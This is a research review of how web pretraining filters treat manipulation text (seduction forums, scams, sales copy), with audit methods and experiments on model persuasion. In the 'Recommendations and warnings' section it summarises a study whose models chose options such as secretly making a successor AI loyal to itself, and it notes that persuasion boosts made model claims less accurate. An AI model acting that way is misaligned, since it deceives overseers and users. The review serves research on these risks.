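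### Why the study can't test crude forum text

Forums hardly appear in the sample. According to the dataset card for *AboutMe*, each site contributes one random page, and only if exactly one of its addresses looks like an About page. A seduction forum with 100,000 threads therefore contributes no more pages than a plumber's five-page site, and many forums contribute none because they have no About page. The good results for individuals come from people who describe their work on their own websites, so those results can't be extended to anonymous forum members swapping tactics.

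*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) is a better source on colloquial text. The researchers searched 12 training corpora for African American Language, a variety of English with its own rules. It has nothing to do with crudeness or manipulation, but many of the available examples come from social media, where people write informally. Most of the 16 language, toxicity and quality filters they tested were more likely to keep White Mainstream English than African American Language. The gap was particularly large for social media posts and song lyrics.

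A classifier labelled 0.12% of RefinedWeb's pages as African American Language, about 0.03% of FineWeb's and 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu's. The enrichment factor from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu is about 0.03, a far heavier loss than any group had in *AboutMe*. FineWeb's share may be lower than RefinedWeb's partly because of FineWeb's rules on short and repeated lines, which are both found in song lyrics. Forum threads with many quotations have a similar layout.

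However, the labels are unreliable. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers to check texts from C4. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts that the classifier had labelled with the lowest confidence, but only 23% of those it had labelled with the highest. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and musicians' names. FineWeb-Edu's classifier would probably remove such lists, so some of the apparent loss of colloquial writing may be a loss of spam.

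## How manipulation text could be counted directly

The page types that Wettig and colleagues used and the occupations in *AboutMe* are only proxies for manipulation, since most tutorials and coaches are honest. A direct count would require people to read pages, identify the manipulation playbooks, and check how many each filter keeps. Nobody seems to have published such a count for sales copy, scams, seduction advice or self-help in C4, RefinedWeb or FineWeb.

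### The nearest existing counts

Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) came closest to counting manipulation text directly in *Towards Safer Pretraining*. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb for five kinds of harm. For each kind, they separated pages that promote or teach the harm from pages that only discuss it, such as news reports. Their category for illegal activities includes detailed guides to financial fraud, so it covers some manipulation manuals.

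| Pages about illegal activities | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote or teach them | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Only discuss them | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

Pages that teach crime make up about the same share of the filtered corpora as of the raw crawl, while pages that discuss crime make up a share two to four times as large. But smuggling accounted for 47% of the harmful pages in this category and hacking for 33%. Fraud and everything else made up at most a fifth, or about 0.16% of Common Crawl's pages, and a large change in that fifth would barely affect the totals.

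GPT-4o also made mistakes. On a test set labelled by experts, 77% of the pages it flagged as promoting or teaching illegal activities were flagged correctly, and it found 77% of the pages it should have flagged. The test set had only 21 such pages, so neither figure is precise. The three million pages did contain some manipulation advice, including instructions to send a man a photo of a fake positive pregnancy test and copy in his girlfriend.

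The Washington Post (2023) ranked the websites in C4 by number of tokens. Business and industrial sites accounted for 16% of the tokens it could categorise, and personal blogs for 3.8%. Kickstarter, where people ask for money to fund projects, ranked 25th. Thrive Global, a site about beating burnout, ranked 175th, and the crude forum 4chan about 4.3 millionth.

This ranking is weak evidence for the hypothesis because it covers only the finished corpus. 4chan deletes its threads quickly, so the crawler may have found few of them in the first place. A third of the sites had no category, often because they had gone offline, so fraud sites and old sales pages are probably overrepresented among them. Looking only at the biggest sites would miss most of the text, since the top 1,000 hold just 8% of C4's tokens, according to Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources that make AI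 chatbots sound so smart*.

*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) reports sixteen analyses of ten corpora, including C4, but none of the analyses covers manipulation. The closest finding is that C4 contains a large collection of pages that rearrange the same keywords, probably to attract search engines.

*Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) reports token counts by genre for the English part of HPLT v2, a corpus made from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. The English part has 421 billion tokens of "informational persuasion", meaning advertisements and commercial sites, and 314 billion from discussion forums. These counts come from a version with duplicates removed but without the final cleaning. Myntti and colleagues avoided the cleaned version because cleaning might affect some genres more than others. Comparing the two versions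 by genre would show whether it does.

### Which versions to compare

C4 is the easiest of the three corpora to audit, because Dodge and colleagues released it at three stages of filtering.

| Version of C4 | Filters already run | Pages | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncleaned | Test for English | 1.1 billion | 2.3 TB |
| Cleaned, without the word list | All except banned words | 395 million | 380 GB |
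| Cleaned | All | 365 million | 305 GB |

Comparing the uncleaned version with the middle one shows the combined effect of the surface rules and deduplication, which together kept 36% of all pages. Comparing the middle version with the final one shows the effect of the word list alone, which kept 92% of the remaining pages. An auditor should match pages by web address, because C4 deletes lines and the text of a surviving page may have changed.

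A simple first step, which needs no labelling, would be to list fifty seduction forums and fifty self-improvement magazines and count each site's pages in all three versions. The count would include harmless forum threads, but it would be the first real measurement of how C4's filtering affected such sites.

The simplest check for FineWeb is to compare it with FineWeb-Edu, but this shows only what the educational classifier removed. The classifier is public, so an auditor can also score every page and see how far the removed ones fell below the cut-off of 3. To test FineWeb's earlier filters, the auditor would have to run the published steps on raw pages from a Common Crawl snapshot.

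RefinedWeb is harder to audit, since only 600 billion of its 5 trillion tokens are public. If a page is missing from the public part, a filter may have removed it, or it may be in the unreleased 88%.

### How many pages to label

The sample size depends on the survival rate *p* and on the margin of error *d* that the auditor will accept. For a 95% confidence interval, the number of playbooks needed is

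*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

If about 30% of playbooks survive filtering and the margin of error is 3 percentage points, the sample size *n* is 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.0009, or about 900. The audit needs that many documents from each genre, all taken from the version before filtering.

The share of pages that are seduction playbooks is unknown, but suppose it is one in 20,000. A random sample would then need 18 million pages to include 900 of them. Reading the whole sample at 30 seconds a page would take 150,000 hours, or about 75 years of full-time work. Even if fraud guides made up 0.16% of pages, the highest share consistent with the figures from Mendu and colleagues, finding 900 would take more than half a million random pages.

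Estimates of how common a genre is also depend on how the pages were collected. According to *Beyond the English Web* (2021), persuasive text is one of the four most common genres in collections of Finnish, French and Swedish web pages but relatively uncommon in the English collection, possibly because researchers compiled the collections differently.

The figure of 900 holds only if the pages are independent, but threads from one forum share a layout and style, so they tend to pass or fail together. If *m* pages come from each site and their outcomes have a correlation of *r*, the effective sample size is *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]. With ten pages from each of 90 sites and a correlation of 0.3, the 900 pages are equivalent to about 243 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 3 points to almost 6. Taking one or two pages from each of several hundred sites is better.

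Comparing two genres is also less precise than measuring one. If 35% of self-help playbooks and 30% of seduction playbooks survived, with 900 independent pages of each, the 5-point gap would have a margin of error of 4.3 points. The hypothesis predicts a much larger gap, so 900 pages of each should be enough to test it.

### Searching for candidates

Since random sampling by hand is impractical, the auditor has to search for likely manipulation playbooks. The search must cover the unfiltered pages, because a finished corpus contains only pages that the filters kept. Most existing search tools cover finished corpora, so the auditor would probably have to build a new index.

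A direct count looks feasible. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) indexed a 363 GB snapshot of FineWeb in under nine hours with Elasticsearch, a widely used search program. At the same speed, indexing the uncleaned C4 would take about 55 hours, and the index would fill nearly 4 TB.

The tool can search for exact phrases, combinations of words, or near-matches that allow for typing errors. Near-match searches are useful for forum threads, where people misspell things, but they are slower, averaging about 3.5 seconds on the German pages compared with less than 0.2 seconds for the other searches.

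Each genre needs its own search. Sales letters can be found by their standard phrases about guarantees and deadlines, and fraud messages by matching them against collections of known scams. Forum threads need the most effort, because Parmar and colleagues found little conversational text in more than 90 snapshots. Comments under articles are also worth searching, because *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that some of their text reaches the final corpus.

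A search for manipulation playbooks can also return pages that aren't playbooks, so the number of results has to be corrected by checking a sample. When Elazar and colleagues counted phone numbers and email addresses, they checked 100 random matches by hand for each corpus and adjusted the totals accordingly. In C4, 92% of the apparent phone numbers were real, but only 56% of the apparent IP addresses were. If a search for seduction playbooks returned 40,000 pages and 12 of 100 checked pages were real playbooks, the estimate would be 4,800, with a 95% interval from about 2,800 to 7,900. This estimate would still leave out any playbooks that the search missed.

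### How the search biases the result

The missed pages are the biggest problem, because a search that works best on fluent text will mostly find fluent playbooks, which may also be the ones the filters keep. A sentence like "Build rapport before you ask for a favour" is easier to search for than a thread that makes the same point in abbreviations and private jokes.

Suppose a crawl contains 500 polished playbooks and 500 crude ones, and a filter keeps 60% of the polished ones and 10% of the crude ones. The true survival rate is 35%. If the search finds 80% of the polished playbooks and 20% of the crude ones, the sample has 400 polished pages with 240 survivors and 100 crude pages with 10 survivors. The measured rate is then 250 out of 500, or 50%. A larger sample found the same way would have the same bias, but a narrower confidence interval.

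If the auditor knows what share of each kind the search finds, they can correct the estimate by counting each polished page as 1/0.8 pages and each crude page as 1/0.2, which brings it back to 35%. Reporting the two kinds separately also avoids the error, as long as the search is unbiased within each kind.

A second search can be used to estimate what share of the crude playbooks the first one finds. If a word search finds 300, another method finds 200, and 60 appear in both, then the word search found 30% of the other method's 200. That suggests there are about 1,000 in total. This estimate requires the two methods to be independent. Two word searches would tend to find the same easy pages, which would make both look more thorough than they are. A better second method is to take random threads from a list of known forums, whatever words they contain.

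Checking random pages that the search rejected is much less useful. If someone read 3,000 of them and found no playbooks, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. In the uncleaned C4 that would be 1.1 million playbooks, twenty times the 55,000 expected if one page in 20,000 were a playbook.

A language model could do the first reading instead of a word search. Pages in the uncleaned C4 average about 1,300 tokens, so at an assumed price of ten cents per million tokens, reading 18 million random pages would cost about $2,300. If the model found all 900 playbooks but wrongly flagged one page in 1,000, people would have to check about 18,900 pages. That would take them 160 hours, compared with 150,000 hours to read all 18 million. This is probably the best method now, but the count would still be biased if the model missed slangy threads more often than articles.

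Mendu and colleagues used a similar method. One prompt narrowed a million pages down to about 50,000, and experts then labelled 491 pages chosen to cover every topic. The filtering prompt missed nothing on about 200 trial pages, but the researchers found those pages through popular search engines, which probably return few obscure forum threads. Their final labelling prompt also worked badly on other models. GPT-4o found 79% of the harmful pages in the test set with it, while a smaller Llama-based model found 3%. Newer models should do better than either, but an auditor would need to test them on crude and polished pages separately.

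### Writing a labelling guide

Labellers need a written guide with definitions and examples. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025) has a useful starting list of tactics, including false scarcity (pretending that time or stock is short), guilt tripping, and bait and switch (advertising one thing and delivering another). Labellers should record the tactic separately from whether the page uses it, teaches it or warns against it.

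The table suggests rules for the cases most likely to cause disagreement.

| Page | Suggested label |
|---|---|
| A charity's description of coercive control | Protective |
| A fraud warning that quotes a whole scam message | Protective, with a note that it contains a reusable template |
| A novel in which a con man cheats a widow | Fiction, unless it explains the method well enough to copy |
| An advertisement that says "only three left" | Ordinary advertising, unless the page shows that the claim is false |
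| Advice on negotiating a salary | Playbook only if it recommends lies, threats or exploiting a weakness |

Pages that warn about manipulation will be common among the candidates because they use the same words as pages that teach it. When Altemir Marinas and colleagues searched part of an educational version of FineWeb for "vaccines cause autism", the top results included pages that supported the claim and pages that rejected it. A search for "how to isolate your partner" would probably return advice for both abusers and their victims.

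Advertising is hard to label because the text often doesn't show whether a deadline is real. It would help to publish a strict count that includes only pages with visible deception and a broad one that also includes every page with a suspicious deadline. If a similar share of pages passes the filters under both counts, the uncertainty about deadlines doesn't matter much.

Labellers need to read the whole page, because a single clause, such as "even if you have to make it up", can turn negotiation advice into instructions for manipulation.

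Two people should label each page without knowing whether it survived filtering, since someone who expects filters to keep polished text might judge the surviving pages differently. The usual measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two experts who labeled for Mendu and colleagues reached 0.77. Manipulation is probably harder to label than pornography or drug dealing, so a first attempt may well score lower.

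An audit could keep a separate class for pages on which labellers disagree, as the collections in *Beyond the English Web* do for texts whose genre the annotators couldn't agree on. Dropping these pages would make the data look cleaner but would leave out many borderline cases.

Wrong labels can matter more than sampling error. Suppose a filter keeps 30% of playbooks and 50% of protective pages, and a fifth of the pages labelled as playbooks are really protective. The measured survival rate for playbooks would be 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 50%, or 34%, which is 4 points too high and outside the 3-point margin of sampling error.

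The labels should also be independent of the filter. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea, 2025) compared topics before and after an educational filter, as this audit would do with genres, but it used one model trained to predict both a page's topic and its educational value. The same flaw in that model could make both predictions wrong for a page, and the error would look like an effect of the filter.

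### Running the filters

Running each filter separately on all the labelled pages shows what it would remove by itself. Running them in sequence shows what each one removes in practice, which depends on the order. Suppose 900 seduction playbooks are tested, and 200 fail only the word list, 150 fail only the surface rules, 250 fail both, and 300 pass both and so survive in either order. Separately, the word list removes 450 and the surface rules remove 400. If the word list runs first, the surface rules remove only 150 more, which makes them look much weaker than they are.

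Deduplication can't be tested on the sample alone, because most copies of a page will be outside it. The auditor has to search the finished corpus for each sampled page and for copies of its text. The two results can differ. If C4 keeps one copy of a fraud message that appeared on 300 sites, only 0.3% of the pages survive, but the text of the message is still in the corpus.

An audit also needs the exact version of each filter, because running today's banned-word list on old pages could lead to the wrong conclusion about why a page was removed. The Washington Post found more than 72,000 uses of "swastika" in C4, although the word is on the banned list that the newspaper describes. Perhaps the list changed after C4's builders downloaded it, or the newspaper searched a different version of the corpus.

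The results should give an interval for the enrichment factor as well as for the survival rate. C4 kept about 33% of the pages in its uncleaned version. If it kept 30% of playbooks, with an interval from 27% to 33%, the enrichment factor would be 0.90, with an interval from about 0.81 to 0.99.

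## What the surviving text does to a model

Even a complete count of the surviving playbooks would not show how much they change what a model learns. A tactic has to appear often enough in the training data for the model to learn it. What the model learns may also depend on the register, such as forum slang or textbook prose, and on whether the page recommends the tactic or warns against it. Developers then train the model further, and this post-training can strengthen or suppress what it learned from the web.

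No published experiment seems to have compared models trained with and without manipulation playbooks, so the best evidence comes from experiments on medicine, biological weapons, toxic language and AI.

### How often a subject appears

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, wanted to train models that lacked medical knowledge, so they also needed ordinary models that had some. In early trials, even models with 1.8 billion parameters trained on plain FineWeb did badly on the relevant tests, so the researchers switched to FineWeb-Edu. Its classifier roughly doubles the share of health text, which probably helped, though FineWeb-Edu may simply make models better at tests in general.

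They then removed the medical text from FineWeb-Edu in two ways. When they dropped whole documents, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. When they removed only the medical tokens from each document, the fraction was less than 1/7,000. Both methods worked better on larger models.

Part of the gap between the two methods presumably comes from medical passages in documents about something else. Rathi and Radford cite an older example, in which GPT-2 learned some French from English pages that contained an occasional French phrase. Manipulation tactics are scattered across the web in a similar way. A news report on a romance scam may include a paragraph on how the fraudster built trust, and a filter that removes every seduction forum would still leave that paragraph in the data.

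In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to remove almost all text about biology that might help someone build a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without this filtering. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed about 8% of documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage. The filtered models knew much less about the subject than the unfiltered ones and did as well on unrelated tests.

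The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing material, even when trained on up to 300 million tokens of it over 10,000 steps. Safeguards added in post-training usually fail within a few hundred steps. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt.

A developer would struggle to do the same for manipulation. Dangerous biology has its own vocabulary, so filtering on terms such as "pathogen" catches most of it, along with some harmless pages. Filtering on "trust", "favour" and "deadline" would flag a large part of the web. The filters behind C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb also target certain kinds of page rather than subjects, so they can remove a thread on making a girlfriend jealous but keep an advice column that describes the same trick.

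### What quality filters did to toxic output

The clearest test of how a quality filter changes a model's behaviour is several years old and used small models. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different versions of C4 and the Pile. They started from a version of C4 without the banned-word rule so that they could test that rule separately.

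Their quality classifier favoured text that resembled Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Their toxicity filter used Perspective, a Google tool that scores text for obscenity, insults, threats and attacks on identity groups. To measure toxic output, they had each model continue a set of prompts many times and counted how often Perspective flagged the results. They also fine-tuned each model to recognise toxic text.

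| Filter applied to C4 | Text kept | Change in toxic output | Change in recognising toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, mildest | 91% | +7.3% | −0.1% |
| Quality, medium | 73% | +11.1% | +1.2% |
| Quality, strictest | 46% | +9.6% | +1.8% |
| C4's banned words | 79% | −25.6% | −1.8% |
| Toxicity, strictest | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| Removal of the least toxic text | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% |

The quality filters made toxic output slightly more common. One possible reason is that the classifier's scores had little to do with toxicity. High- and low-scoring pages contained similar amounts of profanity and sexual content, and books scored high on quality but contained more of both than most other text. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because removing the highest-scoring text also raised toxic output, by 9.7%.

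The size of the increase is doubtful too. The toxicity score averages the relative changes on three tests, and the largest change was on the test for toxic statements about gender, race and religion. The rate on that test rose from 3.4% with unfiltered C4 to 4.3% with the medium quality filter, and the margins of error overlap. In the results for the toxicity filters, the rate for unfiltered C4 on the same test is 3.9%. With the unfiltered scores from those results as the baseline, the quality filters raise toxic output by only about 3% to 6%.

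The toxicity results are much stronger. Removing crude text with C4's word list alone cut toxic output by a quarter, but it also made the model slightly worse at recognising crude text. If manipulation works the same way, a model trained on few seduction threads would be less likely to produce similar text and slightly worse at recognising it.

However, Perspective doesn't measure manipulation. Like C4's word list, it would miss politely worded coercion, so a model could produce any amount of it without raising its toxicity score.

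### Recommendations and warnings

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether the way a corpus describes bad behaviour affects a model's own behaviour. For some models, they filtered out text about AI rather than manipulation manuals, removing both general discussion of AI and unflattering portrayals of intelligent machines, such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. For others, they added millions of machine-written documents, about 1% of the training text, in which an AI behaves well when the stakes are high.

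The models had 6.9 billion parameters and answered questions with one acceptable and one harmful choice. In one question, an AI can train its successor to follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI itself. The table gives the share of harmful choices before and after post-training, on questions whose scenarios also appeared in the added documents.

| Training text | Before post-training | After post-training |
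|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 41% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 31% |
| Unfiltered, with good examples added | 9% | 12% |
| Text about AI removed, with good examples added | 4% | 11% |

Filtering helped by itself, but it made little difference once the good examples were included. After post-training, filtering lowered the rate by only about two percentage points. The good examples also worked on a second set of questions for which nobody had written matching documents.

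In many of these documents, an AI considers a harmful action and then rejects it, much as the charity's page on coercive control describes a tactic and condemns it. Stories about kind, loyal AIs had much less effect in the same experiments. If the comparison with the charity's page holds, losing protective pages could affect a model's behaviour more than keeping a few extra manuals. But the added documents were written for this purpose and in huge numbers, while the charity has only one page.

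Tice and colleagues also measured the "Dark Triad" personality traits: Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), narcissism and psychopathy. Before post-training, the model trained on little text about AI scored higher on these traits than the model trained on unfiltered data. The researchers think it had learned little about how an AI should behave and its answers were closer to random. Post-training removed most of the differences between models.

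These results are weak evidence of how well a model can manipulate. In the personality test, the model chooses between four possible replies, such as talking to a business rival or spreading rumours about him. A model that always picks the kind reply may still write a convincing rumour when a user asks for one.

### Where persuasive skill comes from

Persuasion experiments measure ability more directly. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100.

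Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. Post-training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o, presumably about the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which reply would change someone's mind, then had the chatbot write at least twelve replies at each turn and send the most promising one. This raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9.

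Persuasiveness also depended on the prompt. A prompt that told the model to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain request to be persuasive. The plain request was more effective than prompts based on two well-known techniques, moral reframing (presenting a position in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (exchanging personal experiences without judgement).

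Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found further evidence that persuasion depends on the amount of information. Elite debaters, including world champions, took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The AI still beat the debaters by 4.1 points after they had practised against it, but its lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to human speed and length.

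So a model's persuasiveness on political questions seems to depend more on its stock of facts, and on how its developers train and prompt it, than on any tricks described in its training data. This weakens the case that a few surviving playbooks matter. But it offers little reassurance about deception, because in the 2025 experiments the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A model can learn to mislead people because misleading them works, even if its training data contains no manipulation manuals.

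These experiments have two limits here. None of them changed the web text a model learned from, so they can't show how much of its skill comes from that text. Changing someone's view on a tax policy is also very different from isolating a partner or emptying a pensioner's bank account, where knowing a tactic might help more than knowing facts.

Researchers also disagree about which kind of later training works. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on conspiracy websites, then on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments. They tested the resulting models on 835 Americans, who read short texts instead of holding a conversation. Training on persuasive arguments increased the change in readers' attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations, a small effect, and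 the final stage added almost nothing. In the larger British experiments, training on 9,000 successful conversations had no clear effect, but choosing between candidate replies did have one.

The difference between reading and conversation may explain part of this. The American experiment is also hard to compare with the others, because GPT-4's texts did no better than neutral ones in it.

*Emergent Persuasion* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned only on examples of benign persuasion. Afterwards, the model also tried more often to persuade people of plainly harmful claims, without being asked to persuade anyone. If pretraining on ordinary web text has a similar effect, a corpus full of well-written, honest persuasion might make a model attempt persuasion more often in general. But the effect may be weaker in pretraining, because persuasion is a small part of the web, while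 fine-tuning concentrates on one kind of text.

### How dropped forum text returns

Filtered web text is rarely a model's only training data. RefinedWeb leaves out Reddit, for example, but many developers add conversation from separate sources. According to the overview by Longpre and colleagues, forums, social media and other dialogue make up 50% of the training text for Google's PaLM and 28% for GLaM, but only 2% for Meta's first LLaMA.

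Even a small separate source can cancel out a filter's effect. FineWeb-Edu's classifier cut comment sections and forums from 8.3% of Wettig and colleagues' corpus to about 4.2%. Suppose a developer takes 80% of a training mix from this filtered text and 5% from a separate forum collection. Comment sections and forums then make up 0.8 × 4.2% + 5%, or 8.4% of the mix, about the same share as before filtering.

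Su and colleagues rewrote low-scoring pages with a language model, which brings the advice back into the training data without its original style. A seduction thread that returns through a Reddit collection keeps its slang and any replies that call the advice creepy. If a language model condenses the thread into a clean paragraph, it may keep the technique and drop the objections.

Books are a third route for seduction guides and sales manuals, and they never pass through a web filter. When Longpre and colleagues removed books from the Pile, toxic output fell by 6%, although books made up only 7% of the text. They didn't study manipulation, but the result shows that a model can learn toxic language from professionally edited text.

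### Does the skew matter?

Filtering may matter because it changes the style of what a model learns from. If filters keep respectable wording and drop the rest, most of a model's training text about manipulation will be written like a magazine or a textbook. On a forum, readers can tell from the contempt and boasting what the advice is for. "Alternating warmth and distance can deepen attachment" gives no sign of that purpose, and a model could repeat it to someone who asks how to keep a partner interested. The model might also come to associate manipulation with bad language and fail to recognize it in polite language.

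The opposing argument is that a model can learn manipulative tactics without any particular page. Novels show people lying to each other, news reports explain frauds, psychologists publish research on compliance, and charities describe abuse in detail so that victims can recognise it. These sources cover nearly every tactic in a seduction thread or a fraud script. Post-training then strongly affects whether the model uses the tactics it has learned.

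The second argument is stronger on what a model knows. The medical and biological experiments suggest that a developer has to remove nearly every mention of a subject to make a model ignorant of it, and no web filter comes close to that for manipulation. A model could still be ignorant of a narrow part of the subject that is missing from its training data, such as the private jargon of one forum.

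This doesn't settle the argument about style. Two models could have learned the same tactics and still differ in how they phrase advice or which requests they classify as manipulative. The toxicity results suggest that such differences are real but small, since even the strictest toxicity filter made models only about 5% worse at detecting toxic text.

Researchers could settle much of this without training a model from scratch. In one experiment, Tice and colleagues trained a finished model on a further billion tokens of text, half of it good examples, and harmful choices, measured before post-training, fell from 45% to 1%. Researchers could similarly train separate copies of a model on two sets of playbooks that teach the same tactics, one in forum slang and one in polished prose, and on a third set with warnings. After giving each copy the same post-training, they could test how often it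 recommends a tactic and how often it recognises one.

### What developers now filter for

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the safety filtering of pretraining text for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The company removed duplicates, sexual and other "not safe for work" content, and sensitive personal data, and says that future filtering will detect individual harms. It lists no filter for manipulation, and didn't include manipulation among the four risk categories it assessed in the finished model: biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and cyber offence.

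The filter for sexual content probably catches some seduction threads and may catch the charity's page too. For other harmful material, the company relies on post-training to teach Beam to refuse. In the company's own tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones.

Quality filters removed far more text. Of 101 trillion tokens of English web text, 47 trillion remained after deduplication, 15 trillion after surface rules and 6.7 trillion after a quality classifier. Reflection AI trained this classifier itself because the two best-known public ones did badly on a small set of difficult pages it had labelled by hand. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, DCLM's classifier scored 0.65, FineWeb-Edu's 0.52 and Reflection AI's 0.91.

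Some of those pages were well-written documents on taboo subjects, and a polished manipulation manual fits that description. How the new classifier scores such a manual depends on whether its training labels reward the writing or penalise the subject. The score matters more than it would with a simple cut-off, because Beam trained on the best-scoring web pages about twice.
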